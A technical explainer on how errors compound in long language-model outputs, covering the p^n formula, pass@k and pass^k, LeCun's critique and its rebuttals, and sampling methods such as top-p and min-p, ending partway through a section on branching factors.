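# How errors compound in long language-model outputs, and what success by repeated sampling shows

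## Steps, samples and the arithmetic of long outputs

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. It writes by repeating that prediction, one short piece at a time. A long answer, or a long task in which the model operates other software, therefore depends on hundreds or thousands of small choices, and one bad choice can spoil the result. A run of steps is less likely to be free of errors the longer it gets. But each new attempt raises the chance that at least one attempt comes out well. Disputes over what models can do in long outputs and tasks often depend on which of these two probabilities somebody has measured.

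### How a model produces text

A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end of the answer or the text reaches a length limit. Researchers call this autoregressive generation, because each output becomes part of the next input.

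Since the draw is random, the same prompt usually gives different text on different runs. Each run is a sample. The loop can't delete a bad token, so the token stays in the context for every later prediction. A model can correct itself only by writing more tokens.

Step accuracy is the total probability of all acceptable continuations, meaning any next step from which the task can still end well. After "the capital of Australia is", nearly all the probability should fall on one continuation, but after "she opened the", dozens of words would do, perhaps none of them with more than a few percent. Because a token's probability is not the chance that it is right, a model can draw one unlikely token after another and still have a step accuracy close to 1.

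### What counts as a step

A step may be a token, a move in a puzzle, a turn in a conversation, or a tool call, which is a request from the model to other software such as a database. A turn can contain several tool calls, and a tool call contains many tokens. An accuracy figure therefore means little without its unit. If a model completes a task two times in three, using 6 tool calls of 50 tokens each, and the errors are spread evenly, the same performance can be reported as 93.5% accuracy per tool call or 99.86% per token.

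*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes steps from turns in an experiment where models keep a running total. A step is one lookup and one addition, and a turn is one exchange with the model, which may include several steps. The paper counts a step as correct if the update is right, even if the total it started from was wrong. Task accuracy counts only runs with no mistakes.

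Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, doubt that any single count can define a long task for agents, meaning models that act through tools in a loop. One run in their study lasted 98 agent actions and 22 minutes, but the only two actions that mattered were those that changed outside systems, when the agent renamed a user account and sent a message to the wrong person. The researchers also distinguish the steps a task requires from the steps a run takes, since repeated failures can stretch a task from twenty operations to eighty. Any analysis that relates failure to observed length has to allow for this, because some runs are long only because they went wrong.

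### The chance that every step succeeds

Suppose a task takes n steps and fails if any step fails. The chance of success is the chance that step one is right, times the chance that step two is right given that step one was, and so on to step n. This holds for any sequence, and if each of those chances equals p, the product is p^n.

| Step accuracy p | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | 50% horizon length |
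|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 36.6% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 693 steps |

If errors are independent, a hundred steps at 0.99 accuracy and a thousand steps at 0.999 have almost the same chance of containing no errors, about 37%, because both have one expected error. When the per-step accuracy p is high, the chance that all n steps are correct depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors, n(1 − p).

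The last column gives the horizon length H, the number of steps at which the chance of complete success falls to a stated level s. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives H = ln(s)/ln(p), rounded up to a whole step. When the error rate 1 − p is small, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.693/(1 − p). Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lengthens the horizon about tenfold, here from 69 steps to 693.

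The same gain in accuracy therefore adds more length the closer p is to 1. An extra tenth of a percentage point lengthens the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 77 if accuracy starts at 99%, and from 347 to 693 if it starts at 99.8%. The computer scientist Yann LeCun used the formula in 2023 to argue that long outputs must go wrong. But Sinha and colleagues draw an encouraging lesson from it, that scores on short tasks can rise by ever smaller amounts while the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling.

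The choice of s matters as much as the choice of unit. A model with step accuracy 0.999 completes 693 steps without an error about 50% of the time, about 105 steps 90% of the time, and about 10 steps 99% of the time.

### Three assumptions inside p^n

The formula holds if step accuracy is constant, the steps are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for the derivation, but they found that accuracy falls as a run goes on. Wang and colleagues call p^n "only a baseline".

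The assumption of constant step accuracy fails when some tasks are harder than others, and raising the average accuracy p to the power n can then greatly underestimate the success rate. Suppose half of all tasks have a step accuracy of 0.999 and the other half 0.981. The average is 0.99, so p^n gives a success rate of 37% for 100-step tasks. The actual rate is about 53%, because 90.5% of the easy half and 14.7% of the hard half succeed. The gap is wider over 1,000 steps, where the mixture still succeeds 18% of the time, nearly all of it on easy tasks, while p^n gives 0.004%.

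This happens only when the per-step success rate varies between tasks. If every task instead has fifty steps at 0.999 and fifty at 0.981, the overall success rate is 36.5%, slightly below the 36.6% given by the plain formula.

Mixed difficulty also makes the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, fall over the course of a run. In the mixture, it starts at 1% per step. After 100 steps, most of the hard tasks have failed and easy ones make up 86% of the survivors, so the hazard rate has dropped to about 0.35% even though no task has become easier. Wang and colleagues therefore give each step its own hazard in the general formula, so the chance of surviving n steps is the product of (1 − hazard) over all n steps, whatever pattern the hazards follow.

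Steps are independent if an error at one leaves the chance of error at the others unchanged. When steps are dependent, the same average accuracy per step can produce a success rate far above or below the rate under independence. If 99 runs in 100 are flawless and every step of the remaining run is wrong, average step accuracy is 0.99 and 99% of runs succeed at any length. If every run instead contains exactly one error per hundred steps, the average is still 0.99, but no 100-step run succeeds.

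Recovery means noticing and repairing an error before it ruins the task. Wang and colleagues illustrate how much it matters with a small model and invented numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that already carries an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps, matching p^n for p = 0.97. If the agent also has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error at each step, about 60% of runs are clean after 100 steps, even though clean runs pick up errors at the same rate.

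### Several attempts at one problem

So far p has been the accuracy of one step. From here on it is the chance that one whole attempt succeeds. Two measures describe what happens over k attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of them succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For a single problem with independent attempts:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

At a step accuracy of 0.99, one attempt at the 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) is 90%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.7%. At the same step accuracy, one attempt at the 1,000-step task succeeds about 4 times in 100,000, and it takes about 16,000 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success.

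Experimenters do not know p and have to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents that introduced pass^k, gives the standard estimates. If a problem is run m times, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible k-sized selections from those m runs that contain only successes. The estimate of pass@k is 1 minus the share that contain only failures. With 10 successes in 20 runs, pass^5 is 1.6% and pass@5 is 98.4%. Raising the observed 50% to the fifth power would give 3.1% for pass^5, about double what it should be. As Wang and colleagues point out, the estimates also require that earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. For example, an agent that has already issued a refund faces a different problem on its second try.

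Both measures depend on a verifier, such as a test suite, a proof checker, an answer key or a person, to decide whether a sample counts as correct. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built a verifier for 507 simulated business tasks such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. After each attempt, a program checks the final state of the databases. The attempt passes only if every required change was made and no other record changed. Any sequence of tool calls that leads to that state is acceptable.

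Verifiers make mistakes, and these matter most when success is rare. Wang and colleagues write the chance of a false acceptance as the chance that the output is wrong times the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong output. Suppose one attempt in a hundred is right, and the verifier accepts every right answer along with 2% of the wrong ones. Only about a third of the accepted answers are right. In the 1,000-step task above, where success is about 250 times rarer, that share falls to about 0.2%. More attempts do not raise it, because they increase true and false acceptances in the same proportion.

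Programming suits repeated sampling because tests can do much of this sorting. Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, used repeated sampling to study why some attempts succeed and others fail. They took 75 programming problems that the model GPT-4o-mini solved sometimes but not always, had it write five short solution sketches for each, and sampled 25 programs from every sketch. Success rates moved towards 0% or 100% once the sketch was fixed. Most of the variation came from whether the idea was right, and little came from writing the code. This is hard to reconcile with independent steps that each carry a small risk of error. It also limits where the formula for pass@k applies, because attempts that each start from a fresh idea are independent draws, but 25 programs from one bad idea tend to fail together.

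### Two senses of "can do it"

Saying that a model "can" do a task may mean that it sometimes succeeds or that it dependably succeeds. *CORE-Bench* (2024), which tests whether agents can reproduce the computational results of published papers, uses the first sense when it describes how difficult it is to get agents to consistently solve the problems they are "capable" of solving. Its agent, running on GPT-4o, succeeded on 22.2% of the hardest version of the tasks in one trial, and on 8.9% in all three. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, uses pass@3 to measure occasional success and pass^3 to measure consistent success. On one group of 48 tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash scored 54% on pass@3 and 31% on pass^3.

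The gap can be much larger. Li and colleagues gave each model 20 attempts at every task. Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, succeeded on 51.7% of attempts. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% every time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks every time. Its lead over Qwen was therefore about 15 percentage points in success per attempt, and about 37 points in the share of tasks solved every time.

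These figures show that the tasks differ in difficulty. If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would pass all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of tasks. It did so on 47.5%, which means that it handles close to half the tasks almost without fail and that most of its failures come from the rest. The attempts were also not exact repeats. A second language model played the customer and worded its replies differently each time, so passing all 20 attempts included coping with that variation.

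Whether occasional success is enough depends on the use. A mathematician with a sound proof checker needs only one correct proof and can discard the failures. A company that lets an agent issue refunds bears the consequences of every attempt. Occasional success should also be compared with chance before it counts as evidence of ability. Someone who guesses at random on a four-option question has a pass@10 of 94% and a pass^10 of about one in a million.

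## LeCun's argument that long outputs must go wrong

In a debate at New York University on 24 March 2023, Yann LeCun used the formula p^n to argue that nobody can make language models reliable over long outputs. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta and had shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind these models. The philosopher Chalmers (2023) addressed the debate's question directly in *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, while LeCun's objection concerned how the models produce text.

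### The tree of correct answers

LeCun summed up his slides in posts copied on a Japanese Scrapbox notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes"). All possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the correct answers form a much smaller tree inside it. LeCun wrote e for the probability that each generated token leaves the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens is correct only if every token stays in the smaller tree, which has probability (1 − e)^n, or p^n with p = 1 − e.

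LeCun accepted that training can make e smaller, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a model towards outputs that people rated highly, may too. But if e stays above zero, the product still shrinks exponentially as n grows. He concluded that a solution would have to make the models non-autoregressive while keeping their fluency. LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard.

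The Harvard slide gives the formula without conditions, but LeCun stated one in a March 2024 interview, which the Lex Fridman Podcast published as *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" but still described the drift as exponential. Fridman asked whether the truth, being common in the training data, might correct an answer that had started to go wrong. LeCun replied that developers can train a model for perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but the rest are too many and too varied to cover. He was describing how e differs between prompts and did not address how errors grow within one answer. If e differs widely between prompts, long answers succeed more often than the average error rate implies, as in the mixture of easy and hard tasks above.

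His redesign replaces token-by-token writing with planning. One module estimates the current state of the world, and a "world model" predicts the state that would follow from an imagined series of actions. A cost function scores the predictions against the goal and safety limits. Before acting, the system searches for the series of actions with the lowest cost. To learn the world model, LeCun proposes a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and leaves out unpredictable details. For text, the system would decide what to say before choosing the words.

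Errors can also accumulate in planning, because LeCun's design runs the same world model repeatedly, each time on the state it has just predicted. His answer is to plan at several levels. For a trip from New York to Paris, the high-level plan starts with getting to the airport, and a lower-level plan covers finding a taxi. This shortens the chain of predictions at each level, but each prediction can still be wrong.

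### LeCun's position since 2025

LeCun showed the formula again at New York University on 10 September 2025, this time with the words "assuming independence of errors", as the trade outlet PPC Land reported. He left Meta late that year and founded a company, AMI Labs, to build world models. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he said in June 2026 that better language models could be one path to human-level AI, but "kind of a slow way". TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* reports that he told CNBC he does not expect generally reliable agents until they are built on world models.

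He set out his current view at more length in a published conversation, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He said that a "pure LLM" does no search. In some systems, a language model writes many candidates and a separate network picks the best. He granted that these systems reason through search, but he no longer counts them as pure LLMs. He also noted that a computer can run and check outputs that are programs or proofs. His claim is now narrower than it was in 2023, because it excludes systems that sample and select. A single model that writes out its reasoning and corrects its own mistakes is a harder case for him, because it needs no second network and is autoregressive from the first token to the last.

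He has also changed his mind about which tasks suit these models. His 2024 slides listed mathematics, reasoning and tool use among the things autoregressive models are not good for. In a 2026 interview, covered by the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網 in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, he assigned code, mathematics and paperwork to language models, and physical prediction and planning to world models. He still held that language models cannot become reliable and safe, because they have no built-in way to check an output against the facts. He conceded that world models can also predict wrongly, but he expected their failures to be easier to find and test.

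### Compounding errors in imitation learning

An older result about imitation learning explains how one mistake can lead to more. In imitation learning, a program learns from the situations an expert met and the action the expert took in each. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this breaks the standard machine-learning assumption that training and test cases come from the same source, because the learner's own actions determine what it meets next.

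When a program learns to steer from a good driver, nearly all its examples show a car in the middle of the road. Sooner or later the program makes a small error and drifts towards the verge. The driver never went there, so the program has no example of what to do. Its next action is therefore more likely to be wrong and may take the car further off course.

In the worst case, a learner errs with probability ε at each step while its surroundings are familiar, and errs at every step after its first mistake. In a task of T steps, a first mistake at step t then leads to T − t + 1 errors in total, so the expected number of errors is about εT²/2 as long as εT is small. With ε = 0.001, the learner makes 4.9 errors on average in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. A learner that recovered at once from every mistake would average 0.1 and 0.2. Ross and Bagnell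 proved an upper bound that also grows with the square of the task's length. It limits how much worse the learner can do than the expert it imitates, and on a task where mistakes do little lasting harm, the gap may be far smaller than the bound.

Ross and Bagnell bounded the expected cost, while LeCun's (1 − e)^n gives the chance of no error at all. In the example, 90.5% of 100-step runs have no errors, whether the learner spirals after a mistake or recovers at once. The errors in a spiral also depend heavily on earlier ones. So the result supports LeCun's belief that mistakes are hard to undo, but contradicts his assumption that errors are independent.

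Ross and Bagnell proposed changing the training data. Training runs over several rounds, and control passes slowly from the expert to the learner, so the learner practises in situations that its own choices produce. They reported improved performance on two video games, *Super Tux Kart* and *Mario Bros.* Once a learner has seen how to get back on course, a mistake throws it off for only a few steps. If getting back takes ten steps on average, the learner in the example makes roughly 1 error in 100 steps and 2 in 200, so the number of errors grows only in proportion to length.

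The commenter Razied applied this to language models in remarks collected in a 2023 LessWrong post, *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*. A model learns from text that people wrote, but when it generates an answer it reads its own text. Razied's example was chess commentary, in which ChatGPT would at some point write that a queen had been captured when it was still on the board. Chess books do not contain mistakes of that kind, so the model has no example of how to continue from one and carries on as if the queen were gone. Razied blamed pure imitation. On this view, a model trained on many mistakes and their corrections could stay coherent for a long time while still writing one token at a time, and LeCun's redesign would be unnecessary.

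Razied doubted that anyone could collect enough corrections, and guessed that they would take up many times the volume of the internet. The post's reply was that a model may only need to learn to correct small deviations, because it can then stop mistakes before they grow. Razied later noted that ordinary text already contains many grammatical slips followed by normal sentences, so a model may stay grammatical at any length. Scientific papers should be harder, because they don't show the mistakes their authors made and corrected. People also don't have to write all the corrections themselves. In the training that LeCun described to Manyika, a model produces many outputs, and people or automatic checks rate them. Like Ross and Bagnell's learner, the model then trains on what follows from its own choices.

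### Repairing a wrong token

The bluntest reply in the forum discussion was that "inner monologue works". A model that reasons in writing before it answers may write down a wrong result and then correct it. The chance of a wrong final answer rises with the mistake and falls with the correction, so it does not rise with every token. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) credits this reply to the writer Gwern.

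Whether LeCun's argument holds depends on what e measures. If e is the rate at which a model writes something false, later tokens can correct an error. If e is the rate at which a model writes something from which no good answer can follow, every error is final by definition. His formula then holds if e is constant, but e may be far smaller than the rate of visible mistakes. LeCun's tree requires the second meaning, but the "stupid mistakes" he lists on his slides, such as factual and logical errors, are the kind a model can often correct.

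Some mistakes cannot be repaired. An agent cannot unsend a message, and a model cannot fix an error it never notices. Razied tried the chess example again with GPT-4, which played legal and decent moves until about move 30. It then lost track of the board and suggested three moves, all illegal. Razied decided that "doomed" was too strong. A later section looks at how often agents recover in real work, which is better evidence than one game of chess.

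### Many correct answers

LeCun's tree already allows for many correct answers, so their number does not refute the formula, but it can keep e small where many next words would be acceptable. A multiplication has only one correct result, so a single wrong digit takes the output out of the tree.

Part of the forum dispute was about this difference. Razied offered a second derivation, which compares the model's distribution over texts with the distribution of human writing. Razied argued that if the two differ at all, a typical long text from the model is less probable as human writing than a typical human text is. The ratio of the two probabilities falls as exp(−nτ), where n is the number of tokens and τ is the average gap per token. With a gap of 0.05, a 1,000-token text from the model is about 5 × 10^21 times less probable than a typical human one.

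The post's author accepted the calculation but argued that it has no bearing on quality, because almost any two distributions over long sequences diverge like this. Two historians could each write a sound account of the same battle, yet each would be very unlikely to produce the other's sentences. Quality depends on whether each step makes sense given the text before it.

### Errors that depend on context

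Another forum reply disputed the assumption that errors are independent. Once a model has sampled a token, even an unlikely one, that token stays in the text, and the model tends to continue in a way that is consistent with it. Later choices therefore depend strongly on earlier ones.

But this dependence makes later tokens more likely to be right after a sound opening and more likely to be wrong after a mistake, such as claiming that a queen was captured when it wasn't. Errors therefore cluster. For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more answers free of errors, as in the earlier example where all the errors fell in one run out of a hundred.

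The formula also doesn't require errors to be independent. It only requires that each token have the same chance e of spoiling an answer that is still correct. What happens after the first fatal error makes no difference. To escape exponential decay, a critic has to show that this chance falls as the text grows. One commenter suggested that it might at least not rise, because long documents tend to be modular, with each section depending less on what came before. But Sinha and colleagues found the opposite in their running-total experiment, where accuracy fell as a run went on.

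### Tokens that matter more than others

LeCun's formula gives every token the same chance of ruining the answer. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens are consequential. These "key tokens" include factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic, while local grammar and the text so far largely settle the rest. With k key tokens among n, the paper proposes

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

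where e_key and e_non are the error rates of key tokens and all others. The result depends on how k grows with n. If k grows with the logarithm of n, the chance of success falls only as a power of n. If k grows with the square root, the decay is faster but still slower than exponential. If k stops growing, so does the risk.

The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical 1,000-token answer with 90 key tokens, a 1% error rate on each key token, and no errors elsewhere.

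| How key tokens grow with length | Success at 1,000 tokens | Success at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Constant share of 9% | 40% | 0.01% |
| With the square root of length | 40% | 6% |
| With the logarithm of length | 40% | 30% |
| No further growth | 40% | 40% |

If key tokens make up a constant share of the output, the chance of success still decays exponentially, with an exponent about an eleventh of the original. Having few key tokens therefore delays the collapse, but preventing it requires their number to grow more slowly than the output's length. The other tokens also matter, because if each has even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal error, the chance of getting through 10,000 of them without one is 37%.

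The paper relies on other researchers' measurements, which support the small share much better than the slow growth. The 9% figure comes from a 2024 study by Fang and colleagues, who compared how well a model predicts each token with a long context and with a short one, and found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. But a token can depend on distant context without deciding whether an answer succeeds. Across models, how well a model predicted these tokens correlated closely with its scores on other tasks (about 0.96 in absolute value), while prediction of the remaining tokens had almost no correlation with those scores. In another study that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, altering a well-chosen 5% to 10% of tokens could flip a model's decisions, but the method tests sensitivity to changed text and does not count fatal errors in long answers.

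Arbuzov and colleagues present the slow growth of k as a hypothesis. They concede that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that the decay curves are not fitted to data. They are also inconsistent, because in one place they predict that key tokens will be a small and stable share of all tokens, which would make k grow in proportion to n.

Another of their arguments concerns majority voting, where a model answers a question many times and the most common answer wins. This raised scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. Uniform, independent errors could produce such a gain, contrary to their argument. If 30% of the samples reach the right answer and the other 70% scatter over many wrong ones, the right answer wins the vote even when every token carries the same risk of error.

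### Which assumption carries the argument

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, a post from Stanford University, separates two questions that people in the dispute often confuse. The algebra is valid if the error rate is constant and errors are independent and unrecoverable, but the formula may still be false as a model of the systems people use.

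LeCun's argument depends most on the assumption that models can't recover from errors. It doesn't require errors to be independent, because the probability that an answer is still correct falls exponentially with length as long as the chance of a first fatal error stays constant at each token. Even if that chance varies, long answers will still almost certainly go wrong unless it falls quickly enough as the text grows. But if models repair most of their errors, we can't use the rate of visible mistakes to work out how long an answer can get before it fails.

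Miranda proposes a rival model in which, as in the repair example from Wang and colleagues, an answer that has gone off track has some chance of returning at each step. If a model goes off track with probability 1% per token and gets back with probability 25%, it will after a while be on track 96% of the time, however long the output. Adding a 0.1% risk of permanent failure for each token spent off track brings back exponential decay, but half of all answers have failed for good only after about 18,000 tokens, compared with 69 under the plain formula. LeCun is right that an error rate above zero eventually makes answers fail if it never falls, but how soon they fail depends on the errors that are never repaired.

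Miranda proposes fitting both models to success rates at different lengths, using systems in which a verifier such as the proof checker Lean rejects invalid steps and the language model tries again. The post gives no results yet. LeCun could reply that a language model with a verifier is no longer a pure LLM, so a good fit would not show how well a language model corrects itself unaided.

In a later draft, *Why Energy-Based Models?*, Miranda (2026) calls the formula "a motivation, not a theorem" and suggests that large laboratories have driven e down with more data, computing power and training. As circumstantial evidence, the draft points out that people had to supervise nearly every step a model took in 2022, while long agent runs are routine in 2026. Better error repair could explain those longer runs equally well. The draft also argues that token count may be the wrong measure of length.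 It cites Nouha Dziri and colleagues (2023), whose work LeCun's slide also cites, for the finding that performance collapses as compositional depth increases. This depth is the number of results that each build on an earlier one, so a short calculation can have much more of it than a long letter.

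## Writing open-ended text from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens

Essays and stories have no single right answer, and a writer could swap almost any word in them for another. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^500 different sequences of 500 tokens, or about 10^2349, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Language models still write sensible pages one token at a time, because their success depends on how much probability they put on acceptable continuations at each step, not on how many bad sequences exist.

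### Why the size of the space proves little

The number of acceptable texts also grows exponentially with length. If ten tokens are acceptable at every step, there are 10^500 acceptable texts of 500 tokens. They make up about one sequence in 10^1849, so a program that picked tokens uniformly at random would never write one. But a model that puts 99.99% of its probability on the ten acceptable tokens at each step writes an acceptable text 95% of the time. With 99% on them, it succeeds 0.7% of the time. These two success rates depend only on the probability at each step and the length of the text, not on the size of the vocabulary or the number of acceptable tokens.

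The number of possible combinations measures how hard it is to guess a random password, because the first characters give no hint of the next one. In ordinary text, however, each word narrows down what can sensibly follow, and a model learns those restrictions from its training data.

### The unreliable tail

The probabilities a model computes are never exactly zero, so thousands of unsuitable tokens remain possible at each step. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) calls them the "unreliable tail". If 20,000 bad tokens each have a probability of one in two million, their combined probability is 1%. The chance of drawing at least one in 200 tokens is then 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, and in 500 tokens it is over 99%. Reducing that combined probability to 0.01% lowers the chance for 200 tokens to about 2%.

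The tail exists partly because human text is full of names and words that appear only once or twice in the training data. A model therefore has to leave some probability for rare tokens at every position. It can't do this precisely, so some of that probability lands on tokens no person would write at that point.

One bad token can lead to others, though it doesn't always ruin a text. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the start of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. With pure sampling, which draws each token from the model's unaltered probabilities, the story soon turned to cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a Professor Chuperas Omwell.

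### Temperature, top-k, top-p and min-p

Developers deal with the tail by changing the probabilities just before each draw. In an invented distribution for the token after "She opened the", six words are acceptable: door (40%), window (20%), box (15%), letter (10%), envelope (8%) and piano (3.5%). A second "the" would be a mistake but has a probability of 2.5%. The other 1% is a tail of 10,000 unsuitable tokens, each with a probability of one in a million.

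| Setting | Six good words | Second "the" | Tail | Good words cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.5% | 2.5% | 1% | none |
| Temperature 0.5 | 99.7% | 0.3% | almost 0 | none |
| Temperature 1.5 | 60.7% | 3.1% | 36.2% | none |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 100% | 0 | 0 | letter, envelope, piano |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0.003% | none |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 100% | 0 | 0 | piano |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 100% | 0 | 0 | none |
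| Top-p, p = 0.98 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0 | none |
| Min-p, base 0.1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | piano |
| Min-p, base 0.05 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0 | none |

Sampling at temperature T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours likely tokens. At 0.5, the tail's share falls almost to zero and "door" rises to 66%, but "piano", which is also an acceptable word, drops from 3.5% to 0.5%. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. At 1.5, all 10,000 tail tokens become more likely, and their combined share grows from 1% to 36%.

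Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities. With k = 3, it discards three good words. With k = 40, it keeps all six good words, but also the second "the" and 33 tokens from the tail. No fixed k suits every step. After "the capital of Australia is", k = 40 would keep at least 38 tokens too many.

Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their total probability reaches p. It keeps more tokens when the probability is spread over many of them and fewer when it is concentrated on a few. In this example, p = 0.95 happens to keep exactly the six good words. A slightly lower p would exclude "piano", and a slightly higher one would include the mistake.

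Min-p sampling (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, *Turning Up the Heat*, 2024) multiplies the probability of the most likely token by a base value, usually 0.05 to 0.1, and discards every token whose probability falls below that cutoff. In the example, a base of 0.1 gives a cutoff of 4%, which removes "piano", and a base of 0.05 gives a cutoff of 2%, which keeps the second "the".

Min-p is more useful at high temperatures. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which the model has to fill in what is refracted, reflected and dispersed to make a rainbow. The model assigns "light" a probability of 98.3%, but a temperature of 3 lowers this to 34.4%. At that temperature, top-p still allows "water" and "moisture", while min-p leaves only "light", at 80.9%, and "sunlight", at 19.1%.

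The choice of method also affects whether answers are right. Nguyen and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At temperature 0.7, where the model did best, it solved 36.1% with top-p and 35.2% with min-p. At 1, it solved 17.5% without truncation, 27.7% with top-p and 30.9% with min-p. At 1.5, those scores fell to 0%, 0.7% and 18.4%, and at 3 every method they tested scored zero. Min-p therefore beat top-p only at temperatures that made the model worse.

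Nguyen and colleagues also reported that people preferred text written with min-p. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) found that their analysis had left out the ratings for a second comparison method, a third of the total. The final version of Nguyen and colleagues' paper added the missing ratings to a table but kept its conclusions. The human preference for min-p is therefore much less certain than the calculation of what it cuts.

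All the truncation methods keep or discard a token based on its probability alone, so they cannot distinguish an unusual good word from a common mistake. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has some chance of appearing in real text. But they acknowledge that such thresholds also discard some valid tokens. The guarantee is also weak, because a token that people would write once in a billion times satisfies it.

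### Why the likeliest text is a poor text

Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token every time, is one way to avoid the trouble that unlikely tokens can cause. It amounts to a temperature of zero, and it produces text that is untypical of human writing. If a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical run contains about 400 tails. Human writing similarly contains many words that were not the most predictable choice.

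Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A perplexity of 12 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 12 equally likely tokens. They also counted how often a text ended in a loop, repeating the same phrase at least three times in a row.

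| Source of the text | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Pure sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.9 | 0.8% |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.8 | 0.3% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% |

Greedy decoding got stuck in loops because each time a phrase appeared, the model gave it a higher probability of appearing again. A better search for probable text did not solve the problem. Beam search, which keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones, still ended in a loop 29% of the time when it kept 16 partial texts.

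Holtzman and colleagues suggested that human writing differs from the likeliest text because people avoid stating the obvious. Informative text therefore has to contain surprises. They expected less trouble in translation, where the source sentence determines most of the output. They tested a model with under a billion parameters and no training on instructions, so their results don't show how often current chat models loop. Any model's likeliest text differs from its typical text, though the difference shrinks when nearly all the probability falls on one continuation.

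### The branching factor

Entropy measures how uncertain a draw is. For one step it is H = −Σ p ln p nats, summed over all tokens. It is zero if one token is certain and ln(m) if m tokens are equally likely, so exp(H) gives an effective number of options. In the example, the six words that top-p keeps at 0.95 have an entropy of 1.54 nats and exp(H) of about 4.7, so drawing from them is about as uncertain as drawing from 4.7 equally likely words.

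Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, applied this to whole outputs. They define the branching factor as

B = exp(H(Y₁…Y_N | x) / N)

where H(Y₁…Y_N | x) is the total entropy of N-token outputs Y₁…Y_N to the prompt x. A tree with B branches at every step has B^N complete paths, the same as the effective number of outputs.

The study compared base models from Meta's openly released Llama-2 and Llama-3 families with aligned versions further trained on instructions and human preferences. The tasks were exam questions, news articles, stories, texts that had to avoid certain words, and prompts of random characters. The researchers drew 50 outputs per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The base models' branching factor was usually two to five times that of the aligned models. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could be 12 for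 a base model and 1.2 for an aligned one.

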